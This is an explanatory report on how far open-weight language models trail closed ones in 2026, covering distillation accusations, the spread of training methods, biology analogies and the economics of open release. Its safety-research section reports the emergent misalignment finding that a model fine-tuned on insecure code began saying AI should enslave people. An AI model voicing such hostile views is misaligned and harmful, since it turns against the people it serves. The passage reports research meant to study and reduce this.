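In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) at SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches the chip and AI industries, conclude that the time open models take to match closed ones halves with each era of language models. They identify three eras, defined by scale, reasoning and agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools). For each era, they chose tests suited to its models and timed how long open models took to match the closed model that began it. OpenAI's o1-preview began the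 reasoning era in September 2024, and an updated DeepSeek-R1 matched it eight and a half months later. Claude Opus 4.5 began the agentic era in November 2025, and Kimi K2.6 matched it 4.8 months later.

This is compatible with Epoch's finding that the average gap hardly changed. The leading closed developers keep releasing better models, so an open model can match the first closed model of an era sooner than before and still be just as far behind the newest one. Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic together released a model every 51 days in the agentic era, compared with every 213 days in the first era. The halving is based on only three eras, and the analysts chose the boundaries and tests themselves. When they timed the agentic era from GPT-5.2 instead of Opus 4.5, the catch-up time was six months.

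The longest estimate comes from CAISI, which judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind in the spring of 2026. The model appeared only two months behind on the results DeepSeek selected for its own report.

CAISI had settled on its tests beforehand and included some that developers could not have seen. On a well-known public test of fixing software, V4 Pro solved 74% of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 79%. On CAISI's own unpublished test of rewriting programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. Developers can train their models on tasks that closely resemble a public test, and Epoch suspects that open-weight developers do this more than their closed competitors. Epoch therefore warns that its own estimate of four months is probably too low.

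Everyday work gives a similar impression, although it is harder to measure. Cloutier and colleagues prefer Claude Fable 5 for their own work, although Kimi K3 may score higher on the tests they chose. Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own office, such as designing graphics and writing short research articles. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best closed models did well on clearly defined tasks such as data analysis, while open-weight models struggled even with those.

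### Different skills, different lags

A model can also be close to the frontier overall but far behind in a particular skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open-weight models were about seven months behind in a test of furniture assembly, where models reason about photographs. Governments have measured the lag most carefully for cyberattacks, because defenders can use it to estimate how long they have to prepare.

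The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models' cyber abilities with short tasks and with simulated company networks that a model has to break into. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier in July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Mantell and Stewart reported an Epoch estimate of six to seven months. GLM-5.3 had scored 160 on Epoch's cyber index, above GPT-5.4 from March (157) and below GPT-5.5 from April (162). It also scored below Mythos Preview (165), so the open model was at most a near match for Mythos Preview. Mantell and Stewart warned that some of the scores rested on only a few tests.

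These estimates don't show the gap widening between July and October. Epoch counted back from October, but Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3 in August, when GPT-5.4 was about five months old and GPT-5.5 about four. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concludes from newer tests that the gap has stayed roughly the same.

How far Kimi K3 trails closed models depends on the skill tested. In July, Moonshot described it as behind only two closed models overall. But in a simulated 32-step network attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in the Chrome browser's engine, K3 never gained full control, while the leading models did so about 20 times.

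The table compares results for three open-weight models.

| Open-weight model | Measured on | Closed model it resembles | Time behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek's own choice of tests | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | general tests by CAISI | GPT-5 | 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | general tests by CAISI | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | short cyber tasks by AISI | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
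| GLM-5.2 | simulated networks by AISI | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | general index used by Raschka | Claude Fable 5.1 | 64 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | newer simulated networks by AISI | Claude Mythos 5 | about 5 months |

How far an open-weight model lags behind closed models depends more on the test than on which open-weight model is measured. DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag varies fourfold across tests, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's varies more than twofold. In 2026, open-weight models are roughly two to six months behind on widely used public tests and four to eight months behind on tests that are harder to prepare for.

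### Models that nobody outside has seen

All these studies compare release dates, but a model exists before its developer releases it. If we want to know how far apart the developers are in what they can build, we should compare the dates on which they finished training:

gap in training = measured lag + closed model's wait before release − open model's wait before release

According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI released GPT-4 about seven months (218 days) after it finished training the model. If DeepSeek-V2 caught up 14 months after that release, DeepSeek built a comparable model about 21 months after OpenAI did, minus the time between finishing V2 and releasing it. Cloutier and colleagues assume that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, which would be 114 days before it released Claude Fable 5 to the public.

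Correcting for release delays makes the gap between closed and open models longer only if closed developers wait longer to release their models than open developers do. That seems likely now, because closed developers spend more time on safety tests and sometimes keep a model to themselves for commercial reasons. Epoch gives these delays as another reason its estimate may be too low, since it can't score a model that nobody outside the company can test.

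The longer gap is the relevant one for the pace of building, because the engineers who build OpenAI's next model can already use the company's best unreleased model. An open-weight model that is two months behind the best public model may be half a year behind the one they use, so it is less likely to contain anything they need.

### How distillation works

Followers have several ways to catch up. They read papers, hire people who have worked at the leading companies, build on published weights, and do research of their own. They can also learn from the closed model itself by training on its answers. This is distillation, and the closed developer's API is enough for it:

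1. The follower starts with a model that it has already pretrained, or with weights that someone else has published.
2. It collects many prompts that call for the skill it wants, such as finding faults in a program.
3. It sends the prompts to the closed model and stores the answers, along with any reasoning that the model writes out.
4. It discards bad answers, for example programs that don't run.
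5. It fine-tunes its own model on the remaining pairs of prompts and answers.

In the last step, the training procedure adjusts the weights to make this quantity as small as possible, summed over all the stored answers:

loss = −Σ log p(next word | prompt and the words so far)

Here p is the probability that the follower's model gives to the word the closed model wrote. The loss falls as the follower's model becomes more likely to write the same answers, and the follower can reduce it without having the closed model's weights.

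A follower can also use the closed model to grade its own model's attempts at tasks, then reward its model for high grades during training. Or it can use the closed model to generate thousands of new training tasks.

A model distilled only by imitating another's answers will usually end up somewhat worse than the original. Using the original to mark answers or set practice tasks doesn't impose the same ceiling, because recognising a good answer is often easier than writing one. Dario Amodei's view that distillation can bring Chinese models close to American ones but not past them is therefore plausible for imitation and less certain for these other uses.

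Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

### The accusations of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude. According to Anthropic, they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with the model, violating its terms of service and its ban on use from China. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000.

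Anthropic reported that all three companies focused on what Claude did best, mainly programming, tool use and step-by-step reasoning. DeepSeek asked Claude to grade answers against set criteria and to produce training material by writing out the reasoning behind finished answers. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours.

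Most of the evidence is in Anthropic's own records, and the company benefits if people believe it. In the same post, Anthropic argues that quick Chinese progress doesn't show that export controls on chips have failed, because that progress depends "in significant part" on American models. OpenAI has made a similar accusation, telling a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had systematically collected its models' outputs, according to the law and policy forum Just Security.

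In April, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memo about "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, Axios reported in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). He attributed the campaigns mostly to groups based in China.

Kratsios made a more specific accusation on 22 July, six days after Moonshot put Kimi K3 online. In a post quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026), he wrote, "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop K3. He added that Moonshot ran an internal platform for distilling American models on a large scale, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3*. But Axios quoted him as calling legitimate distillation vital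 to open innovation.

Moonshot did not reply to requests for comment from The Next Web or CyberScoop. China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation was widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. Both statements could be true, since companies in each country could be distilling only their own models, but the second is no defence against the specific charge.

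### How much of the gap distillation closes

None of the accusers has published an estimate of how many months distillation saves. Anthropic writes that a competitor can acquire abilities in "a fraction of the time" that independent development would take, but gives no figure.

Imitating a stronger model can work well, as DeepSeek showed in its January 2025 paper on R1. DeepSeek fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen-32B, a much smaller model than R1, on about 800,000 examples produced largely with R1. The fine-tuned model solved 72.6% of the problems in a hard mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. When DeepSeek instead trained the same small model by trial and error, without R1's answers, it solved only 47%. Imitation therefore closed more than three-quarters of the gap between the independently trained small model and R1, and it took much less computation than trial and error.

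In DeepSeek's experiment, a small model learned from a strong one made by the same company, with full access to its reasoning. The leading Chinese developers, by contrast, are trying to improve models that are already strong, and closed developers often hide part of their models' reasoning. Still, the 3.4 million exchanges with Claude in the Moonshot case were several times the number of examples in DeepSeek's experiment, which was enough material to make a difference.

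Even if the charge about K3 is true, Moonshot could have used Claude Fable 5's answers only in the last part of K3's development, unless it had earlier access to Fable. Anthropic released Fable to the public on 9 June and Moonshot offered K3 five weeks later, on 16 July, but pretraining a model with 2.8 trillion weights takes much longer than that. Fable's answers could still have helped in that last part. MiniMax's overnight switch shows how quickly a prepared developer can start collecting answers from a new model, and post-training can add a great deal. Z.ai stated that GLM-5.3 uses the same pretrained model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training", as noze quotes.

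Other facts suggest that distillation is only part of the explanation. DeepSeek is a leading developer but accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges that Anthropic counted. Z.ai, whose GLM-5.3 came closest to Mythos Preview, was not among the three companies that Anthropic accused in February. Few people outside Anthropic's programme could send prompts to Mythos Preview, so Z.ai probably didn't learn much directly from it, though it may have learned from other closed models.

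Anthropic announced in February that it was strengthening its defences against distillation and sharing information with other companies. If open developers had depended heavily on Claude's answers and the defences had worked, their lag should have grown. Raschka's figures show no sign of this. Moonshot's K3 was 95 days behind in July, and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November. But this is weak evidence against a large effect from distillation, because the defences may have failed, as the accusation about K3 implies.

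### Whether the followers would have got there alone

Suppose a leading company reaches some capability in January and a follower reaches it in May, a lag of four months. The follower may have been working on the same idea and would have finished in May whatever the leader did. Or it may have started only after seeing the leader's model, and learned from that model's answers. The lag is the same in both cases. But if the leader had never built its model, and nobody else had been close, the capability would have first appeared four months later than it did in the first case and, say, two years later in the second.

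A short lag shows that others catch up quickly, but not that they would have built an equally capable model nearly as soon without the leader.

The three eras suggest that followers depend considerably on leaders. In the account of Cloutier and colleagues, a closed developer began each era, and the others then worked out what it had done and reproduced it. In the summer of 2024, Llama 3.1 405B had matched the best closed models, so an open developer had a chance to move ahead. But seven weeks after Llama's release, OpenAI launched o1-preview and put closed models ahead again. If the accusations about distillation are correct, followers depend on leaders even more directly, because training on Claude's answers requires Anthropic to have built Claude first.

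However, followers were already working on the idea behind o1, which is to let models compute for longer before they answer. Cloutier and colleagues note that every major developer was publishing research on it by mid-2024, so somebody else would probably have built a reasoning model before long. A developer can also be behind and still be capable of independent work. Google was a follower for months, even though it has its own chips, a vast research staff and a long record of inventing the methods that everyone uses. In October 2026, its Gemini 4 Argon tied with Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch's general index, three points below the leaders, and Mantell and Stewart called this Google's closest approach to the frontier since February.

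The lag is even weaker evidence about whether open release affects the leaders. If Moonshot had kept the weights of K3.1 Pro private, the open-weight lag in November would have been longer, because people would have had to measure it from an older and weaker model. Claude Fable 5.2 could still have come out on the same day with the same abilities. The leading companies might lose customers when the lag is short, and so have less money for their next model, but we can't tell from the lag whether that has happened, or whether their engineers learned anything new from K3.1 Pro's weights.

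## What published weights and methods give to those building the next model

Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights are useful mainly to someone who wants a model about as good, or somewhat better. But any developer, including Anthropic or OpenAI, can try Moonshot's training methods, even if its own model is already better.

### What a developer can do with weights

Someone who downloads a model's weights doesn't have to pay for pretraining. *Kimi K2 Thinking outperforms proprietary models with new techniques* cites a CNBC figure of $4.6 million for training Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, about $1 million less than DeepSeek reported for its V3 model. A university department can rarely spend that much, so it often can't do a project without free weights. The saving is trivial for the leading American companies, which spend billions of dollars a year on computing.

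Weights can also be the starting point for a better model. Moonshot built Kimi K2.5 by training K2 further on about 15 trillion tokens (fragments of text and images), according to *Kimi K2.5* (2026). K2's weights were public, so any developer was free to do the same, but few others could have afforded it because the further training used about as much data as K2's original pretraining. Fine-tuning is much cheaper, and so is a modest amount of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and the developer rewards its successes.

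A developer can also use a published model to write training data for a new one. The American start-up Thinking Machines did this with Inkling, an open-weight model it released in July 2026. It pretrained Inkling from scratch, then fine-tuned it on examples written by open-weight models, including the Chinese model K2.5. This gave Inkling basic competence before reinforcement learning, in which it made more than 30 million attempts at tasks. The examples accounted for only a small fraction of the computing used in post-training, though Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) drew attention to their Chinese source.

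Inkling ended up better than K2.5 at some things. By Thinking Machines' figures, it solved 63.8% of a set of command-line tasks, compared with 51.3% for K2.5, and the two were about equally good at fixing software. But Claude Fable 5 solved 84.6% of the command-line tasks, and Thinking Machines wrote that Inkling was not the strongest model available, open or closed. Without K2.5, the company could have used another open model or paid people to write the first examples, so K2.5 probably saved it some money and a little time.

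A frontier developer gains little from any of these uses, because it has better weights and its own model can write better examples. It might gain something where an open model is ahead in a particular skill. OpenAI, for example, could have learned something from K3's answers on a test of automating work across business software. K3 led every model on that test, open or closed, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*.

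### What papers and code save

Suppose that one in ten ideas for improving training works, and that a team needs a week to test each one. A team working alone will need ten weeks on average to find an idea that works, while a team that reads about it in a competitor's paper needs one week to check it. The second team saves nine weeks on average, even if its own model is better than the competitor's, as long as it didn't already have the idea.

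Failed experiments can also cost more than the final training run. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other development work rather than to the final training runs of the models it released. If other companies divide their spending similarly, a good paper can save a developer more money than a good set of weights does.

The clearest case is the transformer, the basic design of nearly all current language models. Google researchers published it in 2017, and OpenAI used it the following year to build the first GPT, without needing a trained model from Google.

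Published training code saves engineers from having to write and debug their own. With published *hyperparameters*, settings such as how much each training step changes the weights, developers need fewer trial runs to choose their own. Newcomers save more, since established developers already have working code and settings.

### Cottier's estimates from 2022

Ben Cottier tried to quantify these savings in a 2022 project for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. He studied nine models similar to GPT-3, recorded what each developer had published, and estimated how different choices would have changed the timing of later models. The intervals below are the ranges he was 90% confident in.

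| What the developer publishes | Who or what benefits | Best guess | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's training code (hypothetical) | EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B | 2 months sooner | 1 to 6 months |
| GPT-3's training code (hypothetical) | Meta's OPT-175B | 2 weeks sooner | 1 to 6 weeks |
| GPT-3's hyperparameters | anyone copying GPT-3 | 8% less compute | 1% to 20% |
| GPT-3's hyperparameters | EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B | 2 weeks sooner | 0 to 6 weeks |
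| A large dataset and the code to prepare it (hypothetical) | EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B | 4 weeks sooner | 1 to 10 weeks |
| Access to OPT-175B and BLOOM | performance of existing models on practical tasks | half a month sooner | 0 to 2 months |

Code would have helped EleutherAI's part-time volunteers about four times as much as Meta's engineers. Cottier expected it to help the leading developers even less. He was 90% confident that publishing training code a year or more late would speed up their next models by no more than a month.

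Cottier thought that published weights let more people experiment with prompts and fine-tuning, which improves what an existing model can do. But he concluded that they had probably done little to speed up the building of more advanced models. Open models comparable to GPT-3 arrived more than two years after it, when Google and DeepMind already had better ones. He thought that even an earlier release would not have changed this much, because compute and skilled people limited the building of the next model.

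These are one author's estimates and rest heavily on his judgement, so the ranking of the savings is more believable than the exact numbers. To get the 8%, for example, he first guessed that choosing hyperparameters takes 35% of the total compute. A researcher at an AI company told him it was about 10%. He gave the researcher's figure three times the weight of his own and arrived at 16%, then halved this because a developer copying GPT-3 without knowing its settings could have used those of some other model.

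In one of Cottier's cases, an established company benefited from a small group's release. EleutherAI published a large collection of training text called the Pile, and Meta used part of it to train OPT-175B. Cottier thought this might have saved Meta more than a week.

Since 2022, the lag between closed and open-weight models has shrunk from two years to months, so Cottier's point about late arrival is much weaker. Developers also now get more of a model's ability from post-training, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, and they can post-train weights that someone else has published. Cottier's other point, that compute and skilled people limit the next frontier model, still holds.

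### How the method behind R1 spread

When DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, it also described how it had trained the model to reason. It used an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which it had introduced a year earlier in a paper on mathematics. In simplified form, it works like this:

1. The model answers the same question several times.
2. A program checks the answers and gives each a reward, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
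3. The program compares each reward with those of the other answers:

   advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

4. The training procedure changes the weights so that the model becomes more likely to produce answers with a positive advantage and less likely to produce the others.

If 4 of 16 answers are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Older methods trained a second large model to estimate how well the first would do. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves memory and computation.

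Within days of R1's release, researchers at Berkeley reported reproducing the effect on a small scale, in a number puzzle, for less than $30 in computing. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, began a public project to rebuild the data and code that DeepSeek had not released. Alibaba used GRPO for Qwen3 that spring, and Mistral in France and Z.ai in China used versions of it for their own reasoning models that summer.

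Copying the method from the paper was not simple, however. Researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University applied GRPO to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. DeepSeek had trained the same model by trial and error to score 47% in a mathematics competition, but the researchers got only 30% at first. After several changes, such as skipping questions that the model always got right or always got wrong, they reached 50% with half as many training steps as DeepSeek. In March 2025, two months after R1's release, they published the improved method, DAPO, with its code and data. They had needed both DeepSeek's paper and Alibaba's weights to develop it.

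In November 2025 Nathan Lambert wrote that many Chinese companies had roughly caught up with the best open models in only six months (quoted in Willison, 2025). Some had started building such models only after DeepSeek's success. DeepSeek's papers and weights probably helped, but its success also showed investors and managers that a Chinese company could build such models, and Lambert's remark doesn't separate the two effects.

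All this mostly concerns developers who are catching up. OpenAI and Google had both released reasoning models before R1, so they could not have got the basic idea from it. Anthropic released its first one five weeks after R1, too soon for DeepSeek's paper to have been the main cause. All three may still have borrowed details of the method, but they don't publish enough about their training for outsiders to know.

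### A better way to connect layers

R1 reproduced what a closed developer had already done. In 2026 Moonshot published a method that was new, at least in public, so a frontier developer might gain more from it than from R1.

A language model processes its input through many layers. In the usual design, each layer adds its output to a running total, and the next layer reads that total. The outputs of all earlier layers therefore count equally, and in a deep model each one makes up only a small part of the sum. With Moonshot's method, Attention Residuals, each layer reads a weighted sum instead:

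input to a layer = Σ aᵢ × (output of earlier layer i)

The weights aᵢ add up to 1, and the model recalculates them for every token, so a layer can draw mostly on the earlier layers that matter for that token. Storing every layer's output takes a lot of memory, so Moonshot also developed a version that uses less by grouping the layers into blocks. In its experiments, a model with this version performed as well as an ordinary one while using 20% less training compute, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. Moonshot then used this version in K3.

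Other researchers began building on the method within months. By May 2026, *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) had proposed a variant and compared it with Moonshot's original in models of up to about 8 billion weights. In October, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals*, compared Moonshot's method with ordinary connections in models of 18 and 28 billion weights. They found that it gave the same benefit as using 1.35 times as much compute, and that their own extension gave the same benefit as using 1.58 times as much. In November, the developers of an 80-billion-weight model reported in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) that they had used the block version and improved its results by keeping an extra set of learned scaling factors.

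A rough calculation shows how much time such a method could save a leading developer. A 20% saving means that the same compute goes 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as far. Suppose that a developer's *effective compute*, its hardware multiplied by the efficiency of its methods, grows by a constant factor every year. The months it would otherwise need to achieve the same gain are

months saved = 12 × log(gain) / log(yearly growth)

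| Improvement | Gain | Months saved if effective compute grows 4× a year | Months saved if it grows 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Residuals, by Moonshot's figure | 1.25× | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Attention Residuals, as measured by Qin and colleagues | 1.35× | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| The extension by Qin and colleagues | 1.58× | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| All of K3's improvements over K2 | 2.5× | 7.9 | 4.8 |

These are upper limits for a developer at the frontier. They assume that the developer has not already found an equivalent method, that the gain is as large in its much bigger models, and that it can adopt the method at once. The last row also includes improvements to Moonshot's data and training recipes, which the company has not fully published. Still, one good paper could plausibly bring the next frontier model forward by some weeks. K3's weights would probably save less time for a company that already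 has a better model.

### Whether closed developers use what others publish

Engineers at closed companies read the same papers as everyone else and probably use some of the methods in them. But a company that keeps its architecture secret doesn't announce which parts it borrowed. Nothing public shows whether Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra uses Attention Residuals.

OpenAI's gpt-oss models provide one fairly good piece of evidence that published weights help other developers. OpenAI published the two models' weights in August 2025 and described how it had built them. To let the models handle long texts, it used YaRN, a method that independent researchers, some from EleutherAI and the start-up Nous Research, had developed and tested on Meta's Llama models and published in 2023. Meta's weights thus helped outsiders find a better method, which a leading closed developer then used.

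OpenAI's use of YaRN in gpt-oss doesn't show that its closed models use it too. OpenAI may even have chosen public methods for gpt-oss to avoid revealing its private ones. It also isn't clear that YaRN saved OpenAI any time, since the company sold models that could handle long texts before YaRN existed. The example shows that work done on open weights can reach a closed developer, but not that much of it does.

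### Mice and genes

Biology offers better evidence about cause and effect, because rule changes have sometimes opened access to one set of research materials while access to similar ones stayed the same.

In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled two techniques for genetically engineering mice, called Cre-lox and Onco. Academics who wanted to use these mice had to negotiate licences and report to DuPont every year on their progress. In 1998 and 1999 the US National Institutes of Health reached agreements with the company under which a researcher only had to fill in a one-page form and pay a small fee, according to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016). The agreements didn't affect mice made with other techniques.

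Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2009), in *Of Mice and Academics*, used this difference to measure the effect of openness. They collected 2,171 engineered mice, 130 of them made with DuPont's techniques, and the scientific article that first described each one. Biologists who use such a mouse normally cite that article, so citations show roughly how much research the mouse supports. The economists then compared the two groups before and after the agreements:

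effect = (change for Cre-lox and Onco mice) − (change for the other mice)

Citations to the newly opened mice rose by 30% relative to the others, with a rise of 22% in the first few years and 43% later on. Most of the increase came from senior scientists who had never cited the mouse before, whose citations rose by 38%. Citations by those who had already used it rose by only 13%, which could have been due to chance. The number of new keywords attached to the citing articles also rose, by 26%, which suggests that researchers were using the mice for new lines of research.

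In *Of Mice and Academics* (2016), Murray and colleagues found that people did not engineer fewer new mice after openness increased, though they might have been discouraged because they could no longer expect to control them. The finding is less reassuring about companies, because many of the people who engineer mice are academics, who work for reputation and grants more than for sales.

A study of the human genome found an effect of similar size. The publicly funded Human Genome Project put every gene it sequenced in the public domain. The private company Celera sequenced some genes first, and between 2001 and 2003 it sold access to them and required firms to negotiate a licence for any commercial discovery. Everyone knew that the public project would release the same genes by 2003. In *Intellectual property rights and innovation*, Williams (2012) followed the 1,682 genes that Celera had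 controlled. By 2009 they averaged 1.2 publications each, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year, and about 3% were used in a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4%.

To test whether Celera's genes were simply less interesting, Williams also looked at how research on the same gene changed once Celera lost control of it, and compared Celera's genes with each other by how long the company had held them. She concluded that Celera's restrictions had reduced later research and products by 20 to 30%. The effects were still visible in 2009, although Celera's head start had lasted two years at most.

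But Celera may also have made the whole genome available sooner. The public project had planned to finish in 2005 and moved its target to 2003 after Celera entered the race. Williams points out that if the hope of exclusive rights drew Celera in, genome research as a whole may have happened earlier, even though the restrictions held some of it back. A closed AI company could make the same argument.

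A later study, Sampat and Williams's *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (2019), found that gene patents had no important effect, on average, on later research or investment. It linked successful and unsuccessful patent applications to later research on the genes they covered. The study accounted for the fact that patented genes were already more valuable before anyone patented them, which would make a simple comparison with other genes misleading.

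It isn't clear why patents had so much less effect than Celera's contracts. One possibility is that academics often ignore patents and patent owners rarely sue them, whereas anyone who wanted Celera's data had to accept its terms before seeing it. If so, the important factor is whether researchers can get the material and work with it. In this respect, private weights are more like Celera's data, while a restrictive licence on weights that anyone can download is more like a patent.

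### When compute is scarce

The biological studies measured how much research followed from something that already existed. The closest parallel in AI is work on an existing model, such as fine-tuning it or studying how it behaves. The finding that newcomers benefit most and try new things probably holds for open weights as well.

The Onco mouse example is harder to apply to the next frontier model. A small laboratory with an Onco mouse could make a discovery as important as a large laboratory's, but downloading Kimi K3 doesn't give a small laboratory the chips it needs to train a successor.

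How much this weakens the effect depends on how well ideas can substitute for compute. Suppose that the rate of progress at the frontier is proportional to

(usable ideas)^s × (compute)^(1 − s)

where s is between 0 and 1, and that openness raises the number of usable ideas by 30%, the figure from the mice. If s is 0.5, progress becomes 14% faster, and a model that was a year away arrives about six weeks sooner. If s is 0.2, progress becomes 5% faster and the model arrives less than three weeks sooner. If s is 0, because only compute matters, openness changes nothing. Nobody knows the right value. Moonshot's gains in efficiency suggest that it isn't close to 0, but a 30% increase is also generous, because the leading companies have many ideas that they never publish and would often find the public ones for themselves.

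Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, changed his mind about open release because compute is scarce. When OpenAI started in 2015, he criticised its plan to share its work. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published on the blog in August 2026, he explains that he and other critics did not yet know about compute and scaling. They imagined that a powerful AI would be an algorithm that could leak, and that anyone who had it could become a frontier developer. Now, he writes, people who download an open model "can use it but not improve upon it", which he finds less frightening.

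Alexander is right that most people can't improve an open model enough to overtake the best closed ones, but people do improve open models. The researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua did so, and Thinking Machines used K2.5 to help make a model that beat K2.5 on several tests. Alexander's old worry would apply again if somebody published a method that made frontier training very cheap. Such a method would be much like the leaked algorithm he had imagined, and it could appear in a paper without any weights being released.

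### Safety research on open weights

Even if open weights slightly speed up the building of powerful models, they might speed up safety research more, because people who want to build a better model mostly need to know how to train one, and finished weights don't contain the training recipe. Safety researchers often want to know what a finished model will do and why, and they need the weights for that. The leading companies also already have their own weights, so a release mainly helps outsiders, who do a larger share of safety research than of frontier training.

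Research on *emergent misalignment* shows that outsiders can fine-tune a closed model through an API but need weights to find out what changed inside it. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that after they used OpenAI's API to fine-tune GPT-4o to write insecure code, it also began to give hostile answers to unrelated questions, for instance that AI should enslave people. In June, another group reproduced the effect in open Qwen models, including one with only half a billion weights. They found a single direction in a model's internal activity that was responsible for much of the bad behaviour, and suppressing it removed most of that behaviour.

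Researchers at companies that keep their weights private also use open models. In January 2026, a group that included Anthropic researchers published a study of why chatbots sometimes drift out of their usual helpful character. They worked with open models from Google, Alibaba and Meta, and found a pattern of internal activity that tracks how far a model has drifted. By limiting the drift, they made the models harder to manipulate into harmful answers. Anyone can download the same models and check the result, which would not be possible with Anthropic's own model, Claude.

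Some safety research needs more than weights. In August 2025, researchers from EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere tested whether a developer can keep dangerous biological knowledge out of an open model by filtering it out of the training data. This required pretraining several models with nearly 7 billion weights each, some with the filter and some without. The filtered models resisted long attempts to teach them the missing knowledge through fine-tuning, but could still use it if someone supplied it in the prompt. The work depended on public data and training code, which most developers of open-weight models don't release.

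People who want more capable models use the same weights, though. The researchers who developed YaRN and DAPO needed Llama and Qwen as much as the safety researchers did. Findings from a small Qwen model also may not hold in a frontier model, so some of the safety results may be less useful than they look. The argument that open weights favour safety research is plausible, but it rests on examples rather than a count of what researchers have achieved on each side.

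The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a different reason for doubt in a 2017 paper on openness in AI, arguing that openness about code and science could make the race between developers closer. In a close race, a developer might be unable to win if it used any safety method that took time or made its model less capable. Open release could therefore lead to more safety research but less use of it. This problem is greater for filtering pretraining data than for monitoring a model's internal activity. A developer can add monitoring after training with little extra work, but it has to filter the data before pretraining, and a company that has just finished an expensive pretraining run will be reluctant to start again while its rivals are releasing new models.

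## Whether free models reduce the money for the next frontier model

A developer can't use a better training method if it can't pay for a training run. Open release can make the next frontier model cheaper to build, but it can also reduce what a developer expects to earn from it. Dean Ball, who works for OpenAI, thinks the lost earnings outweigh the savings, and that open release therefore slows frontier development.

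### "Inherently decelerationist"

On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot put Kimi K3 online, Ball wrote on X that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist" because they "deter further AI capex" (copied in full in onusoz, 2026). Capex, or capital expenditure, is spending on lasting assets such as data centres and chips. Ball helped draft the Trump administration's AI action plan and now leads OpenAI's strategic futures team. He called K3 a very good model, about level with the best public models of early 2026 at long programming tasks. He was surprised that self-described accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible, were so excited about open weights.

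His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers spend enormous sums on training because they expect to earn the money back by selling access to the model.
2. They earn much of it in the first few months after release, while the model is still among the best.
3. If anyone can soon download a model that is nearly as good, customers will pay less for the original.
4. Investors who foresee this will put less money into the next training run.
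5. Each advance needs a more expensive run than the last, so the frontier moves more slowly.

The point about the first few months comes from a June essay by Ball, quoted in Willison (2026). Ball was complaining about the government holding up releases, and he wrote that every week of delay cut into the short period in which a developer can recover its costs. A free model that is nearly as good would also shorten that period, by ending it sooner.

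According to Chizhik (2026), in *The Cheap Model That Is Hampering AI Development*, Ball thinks open models spread AI about as fast as closed ones do but significantly slow its development. Neil Chilson, one of his critics, replied that putting AI to work on real problems is also a form of acceleration. He and Ball mostly disagree about whether the pace that matters is that of adoption or development. Another critic, the developer Krish Ray, disagreed about development itself, suggesting that wide distribution may be the most effective way to speed up progress. Ball conceded some of this for the short term but kept his view about the long term.

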